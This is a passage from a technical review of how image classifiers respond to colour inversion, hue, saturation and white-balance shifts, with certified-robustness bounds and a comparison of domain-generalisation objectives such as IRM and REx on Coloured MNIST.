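The network can still detect the edge if it also has the opposite filter, (+1, −1). This filter gives −0.7 on the original and 0.7 on the negative, so it responds only to the negative. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) found that almost every first-layer filter learned by AlexNet, an influential ImageNet network, had a partner close to its opposite. The pairing was weaker in deeper layers.

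For a pair of exactly opposite filters, the sum of the two ReLU outputs is

max(0, r) + max(0, −r) = |r|,

which is the same for a picture and its negative. A second layer that gave both partners equal weight would not be affected by the inversion at all. But nothing in MNIST rewards equal weights. The strokes are always light, so going from left to right, an upright stroke is a rise in brightness followed by a fall. In the negative it's a fall followed by a rise, which in regular MNIST is the pattern of a dark gap between two strokes, such as the hole in a 0. The second layer has learned weights for light strokes and dark gaps, and applies them to a picture where the two have changed places.

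Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this account by changing the first layer. They first showed that one ordinary neuron could not learn to tell coloured edges at a single angle from random noise. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. With three first-layer filters and a second layer to combine them, accuracy reached 99.9 per cent. Two layers are therefore enough in principle, but training on natural images does not necessarily produce such a combination by the second layer. In a trained VGG-16, the best second-layer neuron separated edges from noise with at most 63 per cent accuracy, while the best third-layer neurons reached between 87 and 98 per cent, depending on the angle of the edge.

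Le and Kayal then replaced the first layer with units that ignore the sign of an edge. With p_c for the patch in colour channel c and p̄_c for its average, each unit computes

o = Σ_c α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b,

where the same weights w serve all three channels and α_c is a positive number for each. Inversion turns p_c − p̄_c into its opposite, and the absolute value removes the difference.

| Network and dataset | Regular images | Negatives |
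|---|---|---|
| VGG on CIFAR-10, ordinary first layer | 82.8% | 32.7% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, sign-blind first layer | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary first layer | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, sign-blind first layer | 44.1% | 42.5% |

Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 by 64 pixel images, and every figure is an average over ten training runs. The rows with an ordinary first layer independently replicate the fall in accuracy, both on CIFAR-10 and on a harder dataset. The other rows are good evidence for the mechanism, because changing only the first layer removed nearly all of that fall. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sign, since the new units also discard absolute colour, which probably explains part of their 5 to 8 point drop in accuracy on regular images.

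An experiment by Shang and colleagues comes closer to isolating how much the sign of a response matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with absolute values in place of ReLUs. Its average error over ten training runs was 10.26 per cent, against 10.20 per cent for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, absolute values alone did not give the best results. The sign thus seems to be of some use for ImageNet's thousand finer classes but of little use for CIFAR-10's broad ones, where a network that depends on it could have learned to classify about as well without it.

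### Why a linear classifier must fail

For a classifier with no hidden layers the algebra gives a complete answer. A linear classifier computes a score for each class k,

s_k(x) = Σᵢ w_kᵢ xᵢ + b_k,

and picks the class with the highest. Putting 1 − xᵢ in place of xᵢ gives

s_k(1 − x) = c_k − s_k(x), with c_k = Σᵢ w_kᵢ + 2b_k.

The number c_k depends on the class but not on the picture. If it is the same for all classes, inversion exactly reverses their ranking. Suppose a picture of a 4 has the scores 6 for "4", 3 for "9" and 1 for "0", and c_k = 5 for each class. The negative then has the scores −1, 2 and 4, so the correct class drops from first to last and the classifier picks "0", which originally had the lowest score.

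If the constants differ, the correct class y stays ahead of another class k on the negative only when

s_y(x) − s_k(x) < c_y − c_k.

If the classifier labels the original correctly, the left-hand side is positive for every k, so c_y must be larger than every other constant. Only one class can have the largest constant, so a linear classifier can label both a picture and its negative correctly for at most one class, whatever its training data. On MNIST, it can therefore get both versions right for at most about 11 per cent of the images, the share that show the most common digit, 1.

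Hosseini and colleagues trained softmax regression, a linear classifier that converts its scores to probabilities, on regular MNIST digits. Its accuracy on negatives was 0 per cent. In a linear classifier, inverting an image changes each class's score to a constant for that class minus the original score. An image that was classified correctly before inversion can therefore stay correct only if its class has the largest constant, and the constants evidently differed too little for even that class to be recognised.

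They also trained it on regular and negative digits together, and it reached only about 15 per cent on its own training images. They attributed this to the data not being linearly separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right. The formula above implies the stronger result that, if a training set contains the negative of every picture, no linear classifier can have a lower loss than one that ignores the picture. This is because the average of a class's scores on a picture and its negative is c_k/2, which doesn't depend on the picture, and the usual loss is convex, so replacing both sets of scores with their average never raises the total loss. The best a linear classifier can do is give each digit a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. It then always answers "1", which is right about 11 per cent of the time, not far below the measured 15 per cent.

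A linear classifier fails for a different reason than a CNN does, because no choice of weights would let it classify both regular and negative images well. A multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit is connected to every pixel, falls between the two. It scored about 8 per cent on negatives after training on regular digits, but did well on both polarities after training on both. Hidden layers make a good solution possible but do not ensure that standard training finds it.

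### Negatives of nine classes out of ten

A network that has learned to recognise negative 3s and 7s may have learned only about those two digits, or about negatives in general. To find out which, Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on all regular images and on the negatives of nine classes, then tested them on negatives of the class left out. They repeated this for each of the ten classes and averaged the results.

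They ran every version with and without batch normalisation, a widely used addition to network layers. During training, it subtracts each feature's mean over the current small batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another.

| Network and dataset | Batch normalisation | Trained on regular images only | Negatives of nine classes added |
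|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | no | 8% | 0% |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | yes | 8% | 0% |
| CNN, MNIST | no | 12.2% | 0% |
| CNN, MNIST | yes | 28.3% | 97.7% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | no | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | yes | 38.7% | 75.8% |

The last column gives accuracy on negatives of the left-out class. With batch normalisation, the MNIST network recognised almost every negative of a digit it had seen only in regular form. Hosseini and colleagues also compared the outputs of its second convolutional layer for a 9 and its negative. The outputs were very similar when training had included negatives of the other digits, but differed in a network trained only on regular digits.

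In the nine-class CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trained on regular images classified 75.8 per cent of the negatives correctly. These negatives were made from its training pictures, and it had classified the regular versions with 100 per cent accuracy, so inversion made it misclassify about a quarter of them. Its 79.7 per cent accuracy on regular test images is not a fair baseline, because those pictures were not in the training set.

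Without batch normalisation, adding negatives to the training data reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 12.2 per cent to 0. The network probably learned that no negative belongs to the class whose negatives were left out. If that class is 9, the rule holds for every training example, but a network that follows it misclassifies every negative 9.

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found direct signs that networks can learn to treat a transformation as a clue to identity. They trained networks to recognise 388 people from photographs, some of whom appeared in both regular and transformed versions. Contrast inversion was one of twelve transformations. When only a few people appeared transformed, the networks identified those few almost perfectly from transformed photographs, but mistook transformed photographs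 of other people for them. As more people appeared transformed in training, accuracy on transformed photographs of the others rose, as did a measure of individual neurons' invariance to the transformation. Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where training on 10,000 negatives from eight classes helped the remaining classes more than training on 10,000 from four.

It is less clear why batch normalisation helps networks learn the useful rule. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that it counteracts shifts in the distribution of the features, as its inventors intended. This cannot fully explain the effect, because a trained network ordinarily applies means and standard deviations stored from training, and so rescales a regular image and its negative in the same way. Any benefit must therefore come from the effect of batch normalisation on the weights during training. It is also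 not sufficient on its own, since the multilayer perceptron still scored 0 per cent with it. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two other common additions meant to limit overfitting, made no difference to the result. The benefit of batch normalisation is a solid finding for these small networks, but it has no tested explanation.

The left-out class also had plenty of regular examples, which may matter. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied datasets where a few classes have many images and most have few. Their networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even to changes that affect all classes alike, such as lighting. Rebalancing the data did not fix this. A result of 97.7 per cent for a digit with thousands of regular examples is therefore a poor guide to results for a rare class.

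### Learning about negatives from letters

A CNN can learn to recognise negatives of one kind of object from negatives of another. Hosseini and colleagues trained their CNN on regular and negative notMNIST letters together with regular MNIST digits. It saw no negative digits in training, but it recognised 99.8 per cent of the negatives of its training digits, compared with 29.1 per cent when trained on digits alone. The result was the same whether the letters and digits had twenty separate labels or shared ten, with A given the same label as 0 and so on.

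Accuracy on negative digits depended heavily on the number of negative letters in the training set. With only 10 to 100, it dropped to 0 per cent, well below what the network achieved with none. With 10,000, it reached 99 per cent. The misleading rule from the nine-class experiment is a likely cause of the drop here too, because every negative in training was a letter, and a handful of examples is easier to fit with the rule "negatives are letters" than with a general change in how the network treats edges.

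The structure of the letters also mattered. When random dots and their negatives replaced the letters, accuracy on negative digits remained at about 30 per cent. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) supports the broader point with a synthetic dataset in which objects undergo known changes, including colour inversion. A network's performance on a new task depended more on whether its training had included the changes it had to ignore in that task than on the number of training images, the network's design or the choice of classes.

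### From small networks to present models

These networks are tiny by present standards, and their percentages should not be assumed to hold for current models. Each was trained on tens of thousands of very small images, nearly all from one source. Current models are trained on image collections so large and varied that they almost certainly include X-rays, white text on black and photographic negatives. The premise that the training distribution never produces a negative therefore no longer holds. The letters experiment suggests that enough such images could help a model recognise negatives of objects it has only seen in normal colours. If the images are few and confined to certain subjects, as X-rays are to bones and lungs, the experiment suggests they could make the model worse at recognising those negatives.

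The same change of sign occurs in any model whose first step is a weighted sum of pixel values, including newer designs that cut the picture into patches instead of sliding a filter across it. How later layers process the change depends on training.

Even for a larger network, accuracy on ordinary images does not determine accuracy on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network first trained on JFT-300M, a collection of some 300 million images, and made 30 versions that differed only in the random choices of the final training on ImageNet. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2 per cent and varied by about 0.1 points. On pictures with strongly reduced contrast, it averaged 46.2 per cent and varied by 1.9 points, though the larger network was still far more accurate on these pictures than ResNet-50. Inversion also still lowers the scores of models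 that take in both pictures and text, by 10.1 points on one general test of picture understanding in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026).

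## Hue and brightness shifts: average and worst case

Inverting a picture's colours gives only one result, so a classifier has a single accuracy on inverted pictures. But hue can be shifted by any angle, and each angle gives a different picture, so error can be measured as an average or a worst case. The average-case error is how often the classifier fails at a random angle, and the worst-case error is the fraction of pictures it gets wrong at one or more angles. The two can differ greatly for the same network.

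Write T_θ for a colour change with setting θ, such as the angle of a hue shift, and 1[A] for a number that is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Then

average-case accuracy = E[1[f(T_θ(x)) = y]], with θ drawn at random for each picture;

worst-case accuracy = E[min over θ of 1[f(T_θ(x)) = y]].

A picture counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the classifier gets it right at every setting. If a classifier fails on every picture at 10 per cent of the hue angles, its average-case accuracy is 90 per cent and its worst-case accuracy is 0. If it fails on one picture in ten at all angles, and never on the others, both figures are 90 per cent. A large gap between the two figures means that the failures are spread over many pictures.

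### Searching for a damaging shift

Hosseini and Poovendran estimated worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by random search. For each picture, their program draws a hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel and a saturation shift, applies both equally to all pixels, and leaves the value component unchanged. It repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes, for up to 1,000 tries. The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so an attacker could run it without knowing the network's weights.

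The saturation shift starts at zero and can grow as the search goes on. Trials are numbered from 0, and trial i draws the shift from the range −i/1000 to i/1000, then clips the new saturation to between 0 and 1. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, while the last ones can turn a picture grey or give it garish colours. Hosseini and Poovendran chose this order because pictures with a small change in saturation look more natural.

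| Network | Ordinary test images | Images after the search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, standard training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained against small pixel perturbations | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on original and colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The search fooled the standard VGG16 on about 94 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly, but the first random hue shift fooled it on only a little over 14 per cent of pictures. Its accuracy at a random hue is therefore roughly 80 to 86 per cent, depending on whether the 14 per cent includes pictures it had already misclassified. This means the network still classifies most pictures correctly under most hue shifts.

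The two figures don't isolate hue, because later trials also change saturation. A random search can miss a damaging shift, so 5.7 per cent can only be too high as an estimate of the worst case over both hue and saturation. However, the search would not miss many such shifts. If a picture failed only within a one-degree range of hue, 1,000 random hues would still have about a 94 per cent chance of including one in that range.

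Hosseini and Poovendran also searched for shifts that produced a specific wrong answer, and succeeded in 35.4 per cent of attempts on correctly classified pictures. With nine wrong classes to try, that is an average of about three wrong classes per picture, so the same photograph of a horse might be classified as a deer, a dog or a frog when its colours are shifted in different ways.

Training on colour-shifted copies helped a great deal, but a gap of 21 points remained even though the training shifts covered the full range of hue and saturation. Such a gap is to be expected when the training shifts are random. A picture that fails at 1 per cent of settings adds very little to the average loss, so training does little to correct the failure, but a search of 1,000 trials is almost certain to find it.

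### Why resistance to small perturbations did not help

The second network in the table came from Madry and colleagues, whose training method was then the strongest known defence against adversarial examples. Each training step searches for the most damaging change that alters each channel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03), then trains the network on the changed image. Hosseini and Poovendran tested this network partly to check that their colour shifts did not work by adding something like noise. The network did hardly any better against the shifts than the standard one.

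A hue shift of only a few degrees moves an image outside the region that this training covers. The light orange pixel (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) from the first section has a chroma C of 0.6. At its hue, a small shift of δ degrees changes only the green channel, by 0.6 × δ/60, which reaches 0.03, about the limit, after 3 degrees. A half-turn changes the red and blue channels by 0.6 each, about 19 times the limit.

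The training makes the network's answer stable under any kind of change to a picture, but only if the change is very small. Most hue shifts exceed this limit, and the training does not constrain the network's answer to them. Greyish pictures can be shifted somewhat further before they cross the limit, because their colour channels differ less. No realistic photograph full of strong colours stays within the limit through a full rotation of hue.

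### Average losses on ImageNet

In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) measured the average case for networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They shifted the hue in steps of 10 degrees around the full colour wheel. In a separate test, they multiplied the colourfulness by factors from 0, which gives a black-and-white picture, to 2, in steps of 0.05.

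| Network | Original | Hue shifts up to 30° | All hue shifts | All saturation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 50.1% | 33.1% | 50.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.2% | 54.8% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 78.2% | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 74.7% | 66.1% | 76.2% |

AlexNet's accuracy fell more or less steadily as the hue shift increased to about 80 degrees in either direction, then levelled off. Mertens and colleagues reported that hue shifts caused an average loss of 22.3 per cent of the original accuracy across the five networks. An earlier study had reported an average loss of 31.6 per cent for AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. Mertens and colleagues found a loss of 30.9 per cent for those three, using differently trained copies.

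Under a hue shift, ResNet-50 gave the same answer for 85.7 per cent of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, but for only 56.8 per cent of those it had misclassified. The unchanged correct answers account for 68.8 percentage points of its accuracy under hue shifts. The other 2.5 points come from pictures that it had misclassified in their original colours, so a changed answer can be an improvement.

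Mertens and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to colour seems to come from the architecture and not the training data, because the same architecture behaved similarly after training on other datasets. Their results support this for AlexNet, which kept between 43 and 45 per cent of its answers whichever of three datasets it had trained on. The results do not support it for ResNet-50, which kept 80.0 per cent after training on ImageNet but only 63.2 per cent after training on a version of ImageNet redrawn in the styles of paintings. Further training with random hue and saturation changes also made three of the architectures more stable, without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

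The training recipe probably also explains part of ResNet-50's good result. It scores 80.3 per cent on original pictures, while D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of the same architecture averaged 75.9 per cent, which suggests that this ResNet-50 was trained with a newer and more elaborate recipe. The comparison with ResNet-18 therefore mixes the effect of size with that of training.

### Fixed colour changes and larger networks

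De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced random shifts with fixed distortions. They took the 49,101 colour pictures in ImageNet's validation set and removed one piece of colour information at a time. They set every hue to 0, which turns all colours into shades of red, or every saturation to 0, which leaves a grey picture. Other versions kept only one or two of the red, green and blue channels. (They later tested networks under different hue shifts in *Effect of hue shift towards robustness of convolutional neural networks* (2022).)

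| Network | Original | Every hue set to red | Saturation set to 0 | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 0.9% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 61.6% |

The wrong predictions depended on the imposed colour. When every hue was set to red, networks tended to predict "meat market", "pomegranate" or "red wine". They classified many of the blue images as jellyfish, other underwater subjects or night scenes. The networks had evidently learned to use colour as evidence for a class, which is sensible on ordinary photographs but misleading here. Some of the drop in accuracy may not be a fault, since colour helps define some of ImageNet's finer classes.

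EfficientNet-B7 is a scaled-up version of B0 that also takes larger images as input. Setting the hue to red lowered B0's accuracy by 10.3 points and B7's by only 4.9. De and Pedersen found the same trend in another family of networks. All of these networks date from 2012 to 2021, so their results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current classifier would lose. If the trend has continued, AlexNet's losses in particular are only of historical interest.

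They also tested EfficientNets trained on both ordinary pictures and pictures with small adversarial perturbations, with separate normalisation for each kind. This raised B0's accuracy on the all-red pictures from 66.5 to 69.2 per cent. It raised B7's accuracy on those pictures by one point, but lowered its accuracy on the blue-only pictures from 61.6 to 48.7 per cent. Training on small perturbations can therefore help a little with some large colour changes, but not reliably.

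### Wrong white balance

Cameras can introduce colour errors through white balance, which changes the relative strength of the red, green and blue signals to compensate for the colour of the light. Lamplight, for example, is more orange than daylight. If the correction is wrong, the whole photograph takes on an orange or blue cast. Unlike a hue shift, a cast also tints white and grey, and it moves different colours by different angles. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, point out that people usually discard such photographs. Collections gathered from the internet therefore contain few of them, so networks are rarely trained on such images.

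Testing networks trained on ImageNet required miscoloured versions of pictures whose raw camera data no longer existed. The method for making them uses 1,797 correctly white-balanced photographs, each with ten other renderings that combine five colour temperatures with two camera styles. For each rendering, a fitted formula predicts the altered red, green and blue values from the correct ones and their squares and products. To miscolour a new picture, the program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and blends their formulas.

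The accuracy of six networks fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points on 491,010 pictures made in this way. AlexNet lost 11.2 points, and ResNet-101, a far deeper and more accurate network, lost 10.9. AlexNet still lost more relative to its original accuracy, but ResNet-101's advantage was much smaller than it was for hue shifts.

Afifi and Brown also tested real camera data. They collected 518 raw files showing objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and turned them into 15,098 pictures with software that reproduces a camera's own processing steps. An AlexNet adapted to CIFAR-10 classified 79.2 per cent correctly with automatic white balance and 73.4 per cent with other settings, many of them wrong. On CIFAR-10 itself, emulated errors had reduced the same network's accuracy from 93.3 to 79.7 per cent. The loss of about 6 points is the better estimate of how much a camera's mistakes reduce accuracy,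 although the photographs differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that emulation overstates the effect.

That loss is also easy to reduce. Correcting the white balance before classification raised AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4 to 77.2 per cent, and training on emulated white-balance errors raised it to 78.8 per cent without any correction.

### Comparing hue, saturation and value

Moderate changes in saturation do little harm, but removing colour completely reduces accuracy about as much as a typical hue shift. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, networks lost an average of 22.3 per cent of their original accuracy under hue shifts and 4.0 per cent under saturation changes. These averages are not directly comparable, because a random hue angle is usually a drastic change, while many of the saturation factors between 0 and 2 are mild. VGG16 lost 18.8 per cent of its accuracy when all colour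 was removed and an average of 22.9 per cent under hue shifts. For AlexNet the figures were 40.2 and 41.5 per cent. De and Pedersen's results agree, since setting the hue to red and setting the saturation to 0 did about equal damage to most networks.

Value is harder to place because these experiments mostly hold it fixed. The filter arithmetic from the previous section gives some idea of what to expect. In a grey picture, a value shift adds the same δ to every pixel, and a filter whose weights sum to zero then gives

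Σᵢ wᵢ (pᵢ + δ) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ,

exactly as before. An edge detector should thus be untroubled by a picture that is somewhat lighter or darker overall, as long as no pixel reaches the end of the scale. Once neighbouring pixels do, the cut-off erases the edge between them.

Reducing contrast does harm even when no pixel values are cut off. If all differences between pixel values shrink to a tenth, so do the responses of edge filters, and weak responses may no longer outweigh the constant that a network adds before the ReLU. This may partly explain why strongly reduced contrast did so much damage to D'Amour and colleagues' large network.

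Brightening a colour photograph can also turn faint colour noise in its shadows into patches of visible colour. A nearly black pixel such as (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) has a saturation of 0.5, but it is too dark for anyone to see the colour. A value shift of 0.3 keeps that saturation and gives (0.32, 0.16, 0.16), a visible dull red.

Darkness may also contribute to the very low scores on blue-only pictures, since their greyscale brightness cannot exceed 0.114. But it can't be the main cause of all the losses from missing channels. Green-only pictures can be almost twice as bright as red-only ones, yet De and Pedersen's ResNet scored only slightly higher on them (44.4 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent).

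### Guarantees for accuracy under colour shifts

A search for colour shifts that cause errors can show that a classifier is fragile, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on accuracy for classifiers that apply a random colour change to every picture before classifying it. If two pictures differ by a shift that is small compared with this random change, their randomised versions largely overlap, so the classifier's accuracy on them must be similar.

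Let d(x, x′) be the size of the smallest shift that turns x into x′. Let ψ be an increasing, concave function such that the probability of any event differs by at most ψ(d(x, x′)) between the randomised versions of the two pictures. If the pictures of a new domain are shifted copies of the original ones, and the average size of the shift is at most ε, then

|accuracy on the original domain − accuracy on the shifted domain| ≤ ψ(ε).

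The proof takes two steps. For two pictures a distance d apart, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d). The average difference over all pairs is therefore at most the average of ψ(d), which is no larger than ψ of the average distance because ψ is concave.

If the classifier first rotates the hue by an angle drawn uniformly from the full colour wheel, an image and any hue-shifted copy of it have the same distribution of randomised versions. Then ψ is 0 and no hue shift can change the accuracy. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with hue shifts of up to 180 degrees, Kumar and colleagues certify an accuracy of 87.9 per cent, with a statistical confidence of 99.9 per cent.

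That number is an average-case accuracy, the share of correct answers at a random hue. If the classifier first rotates each picture's hue by a random angle, the same accuracy holds in the worst case, because the resulting hue is random whatever angle an attacker picks. This guarantee applies to one new random rotation per picture. An attacker who can submit a picture many times will eventually get an error, since about one answer in eight is wrong, but the same picture may well be classified correctly on the next attempt. Randomisation also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, because it scrambles their hues too and the classifier can no longer use absolute hue.

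For a second family of shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B and rescale the picture so that its largest channel value is 1. The classifier's own random powers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which gives

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 10, one of the settings they used, doubling the red in every picture (ε = 1) can cost at most 4 percentage points. But random powers that large usually leave one channel hundreds or thousands of times stronger than another. A simpler version openly keeps one channel, chosen at random, and discards the other two. It certifies 87.1 per cent however strongly the channels have been scaled.

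The guarantee for brightness and saturation is weaker. It covers shifts that add a constant to each component and then divide both by the larger of their new maxima. The division prevents clipping but reduces contrast. For example, in a picture whose brightness values have a mean of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, setting θ = 1 adds 0.4 to every value. If no saturation ends up above 1.4, the values are then divided by 1.4, so black rises to 0.29 while the brightest pixels stay at 1. With random settings drawn uniformly from 0 to 12 for both components, a combined shift of size 1 can lower accuracy by at most 8.3 points. The bound applies to the two components together, so there is no separate figure for brightness.

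All these results assume that labels stay the same and that shifts add up, so that applying θ₁ and then θ₂ has the same effect as applying θ₁ + θ₂. Clipped value shifts break the second assumption. Raising a value of 0.95 by 0.3 gives 1, and then lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.7 rather than 0.95. The theorem therefore doesn't cover value shifts as the first section defined them, or the clipped saturation shifts in Hosseini and Poovendran's search.

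The shift must also belong exactly to the chosen family, because otherwise the distance between the two pictures is infinite. Wrong white balance resembles a scaling of the colour channels, but Afifi and Brown stress that cameras then apply further non-linear processing, so the resulting photograph falls outside the family. A faint shadow across half of a picture also falls outside it.

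## Learning what stays the same across training domains

The guarantees of Kumar and colleagues apply only to a colour change specified in advance. Most work on domain generalisation deals with changes that nobody has specified, such as differences between two hospitals' scans. Without a formula for the change, these methods compare several training domains and try to keep only what predicts the label in all of them.

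Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a classifier can score well by using the landscape, then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows in one collection stand on grass, and 90 per cent in a collection from another country. The link between grass and cows is strong in both collections but varies between them, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same. ERM pools the two collections, which loses the information about which link varies.

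A small regression problem from the same paper makes this exact. The task is to predict Y from two variables, X₁, which causes Y, and X₂, which is an effect of Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. If a model uses X₁ alone, its best coefficient is 1 in both. If it uses X₂ alone, the best coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. A model fitted to both variables puts more than 90 per cent of its weight on X₂, because X₂ gives more accurate predictions in the training domains. In a new domain where something else sets X₂, such as a broken instrument, that model's error has no upper limit, while the model that uses X₁ alone works as before.

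### Why colour beats shape in Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image version of this problem, Coloured MNIST. It has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, but a program flips a random quarter of the labels, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75 per cent of the time. The program then colours each digit red or green according to its final label, but swaps the colour for 20 per cent of the digits in one training domain and 10 per cent in the other. In the test domain it swaps the colour for 90 per cent, which reverses the correlation between colour and label.

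In the pooled training data, colour indicates the correct class 85 per cent of the time and shape 75 per cent. Colour and shape are independent given the label, so their odds multiply. Colour gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 for the class it indicates, and shape gives 3 to 1. When they disagree, the odds favour colour by 1.9 to 1. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore always predicts the class that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence. It would be right on 85 per cent of new images from the training domains and 10 per cent of test images.

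This result depends on the label noise. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a classifier with the lowest possible loss would have to rely on shape.

### The objectives and what they penalise

R_e(f) is the expected loss of a classifier f in training domain e. If the domains are equally large, ERM minimises the average of these losses. The other methods either add a penalty for some difference between domains or replace the average with something else.

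Two simple rules for Coloured MNIST can be compared using the logarithmic loss. One uses only colour and assigns a probability of 85 per cent to the class the colour indicates. The other uses only shape and assigns 75 per cent to the class the shape indicates.

| Quantity | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the training domain with 20% colour exceptions | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Loss in the training domain with 10% colour exceptions | 0.34 | 0.56 |
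| Average training loss | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Larger training loss | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Variance of the training losses | 0.0075 | 0 |
| IRMv1 penalty, summed over both domains | 0.015 | 0 |
| Loss in the test domain | 1.72 | 0.56 |

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** requires features for which one and the same classifier is best in every training domain:

minimise Σₑ R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(v ∘ φ) over all v, for every e.

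If φ extracts colour, the best w is 80 per cent confident in one domain and 90 per cent in the other, so no single w satisfies the constraint. If φ extracts shape, the best w is 75 per cent confident in both domains, so one w can satisfy it.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, since every constraint contains another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1. It multiplies the network's scores Φ(x) by a dummy number w and penalises any domain in which changing w from 1 would reduce the loss:

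minimise Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The colour rule is overconfident in the domain with more exceptions and underconfident in the other, which gives derivatives of +0.087 and −0.087. These cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the confidence unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they don't cancel. The shape rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour rule once λ exceeds about 19.

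**Risk extrapolation (REx)**, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises unequal losses. Its more common form is

minimise Σₑ R_e(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)),

where m is the number of training domains. Here the shape rule wins once β exceeds about 37. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a predictor with the same loss in every domain an invariant-risk predictor. This is a different aim from IRM's, and the two can conflict. In the regression problem, the rule based on X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, simply because one is noisier. REx penalises that rule although it uses only the true cause.

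**Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** minimises the loss in the worst training domain:

minimise maxₑ R_e(f).

This does not help on Coloured MNIST, because colour has the lower loss even in the domain where it is less reliable. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a solution of such a problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. Reweighting cannot remove a shortcut that works well in every training domain. (A second form of REx allows negative weights, which is where the word "extrapolation" comes from.)

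**Feature alignment** makes the features φ(x) look alike in every domain, usually without using the labels. CORAL compares their means μ_e and covariance matrices C_e. The original method compared only covariances, and the version for domain generalisation usually adds the means:

minimise Σₑ R_e(w ∘ φ) + λ · Σ over pairs e, e′ of ( ‖μ_e − μ_e′‖² + ‖C_e − C_e′‖² ),

where the last term sums the squared differences between matching entries of the matrices. Adversarial alignment, known as DANN, trains a second network D to guess from φ(x) which domain an image came from, while the featuriser learns to make it fail:

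minimise over φ and w, maximise over D: Σₑ ( R_e(w ∘ φ) − λ · Eₑ[−log D_e(φ(x))] ).

D_e is the probability that D assigns to the correct domain, and Eₑ is the average over images from that domain.

Neither alignment penalty discourages the use of colour in Coloured MNIST. About half the digits are red in each domain, so a feature that records only colour is already aligned. A feature that records both colour and shape is slightly misaligned, because the two indicate the same class for 65 per cent of the digits in one domain and 70 per cent in the other, so alignment, if anything, favours dropping shape. Alignment would be worse in the regression problem, where it would penalise the true cause, X₁, because the variance of X₁ differs between the domains.

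### Accuracy on Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

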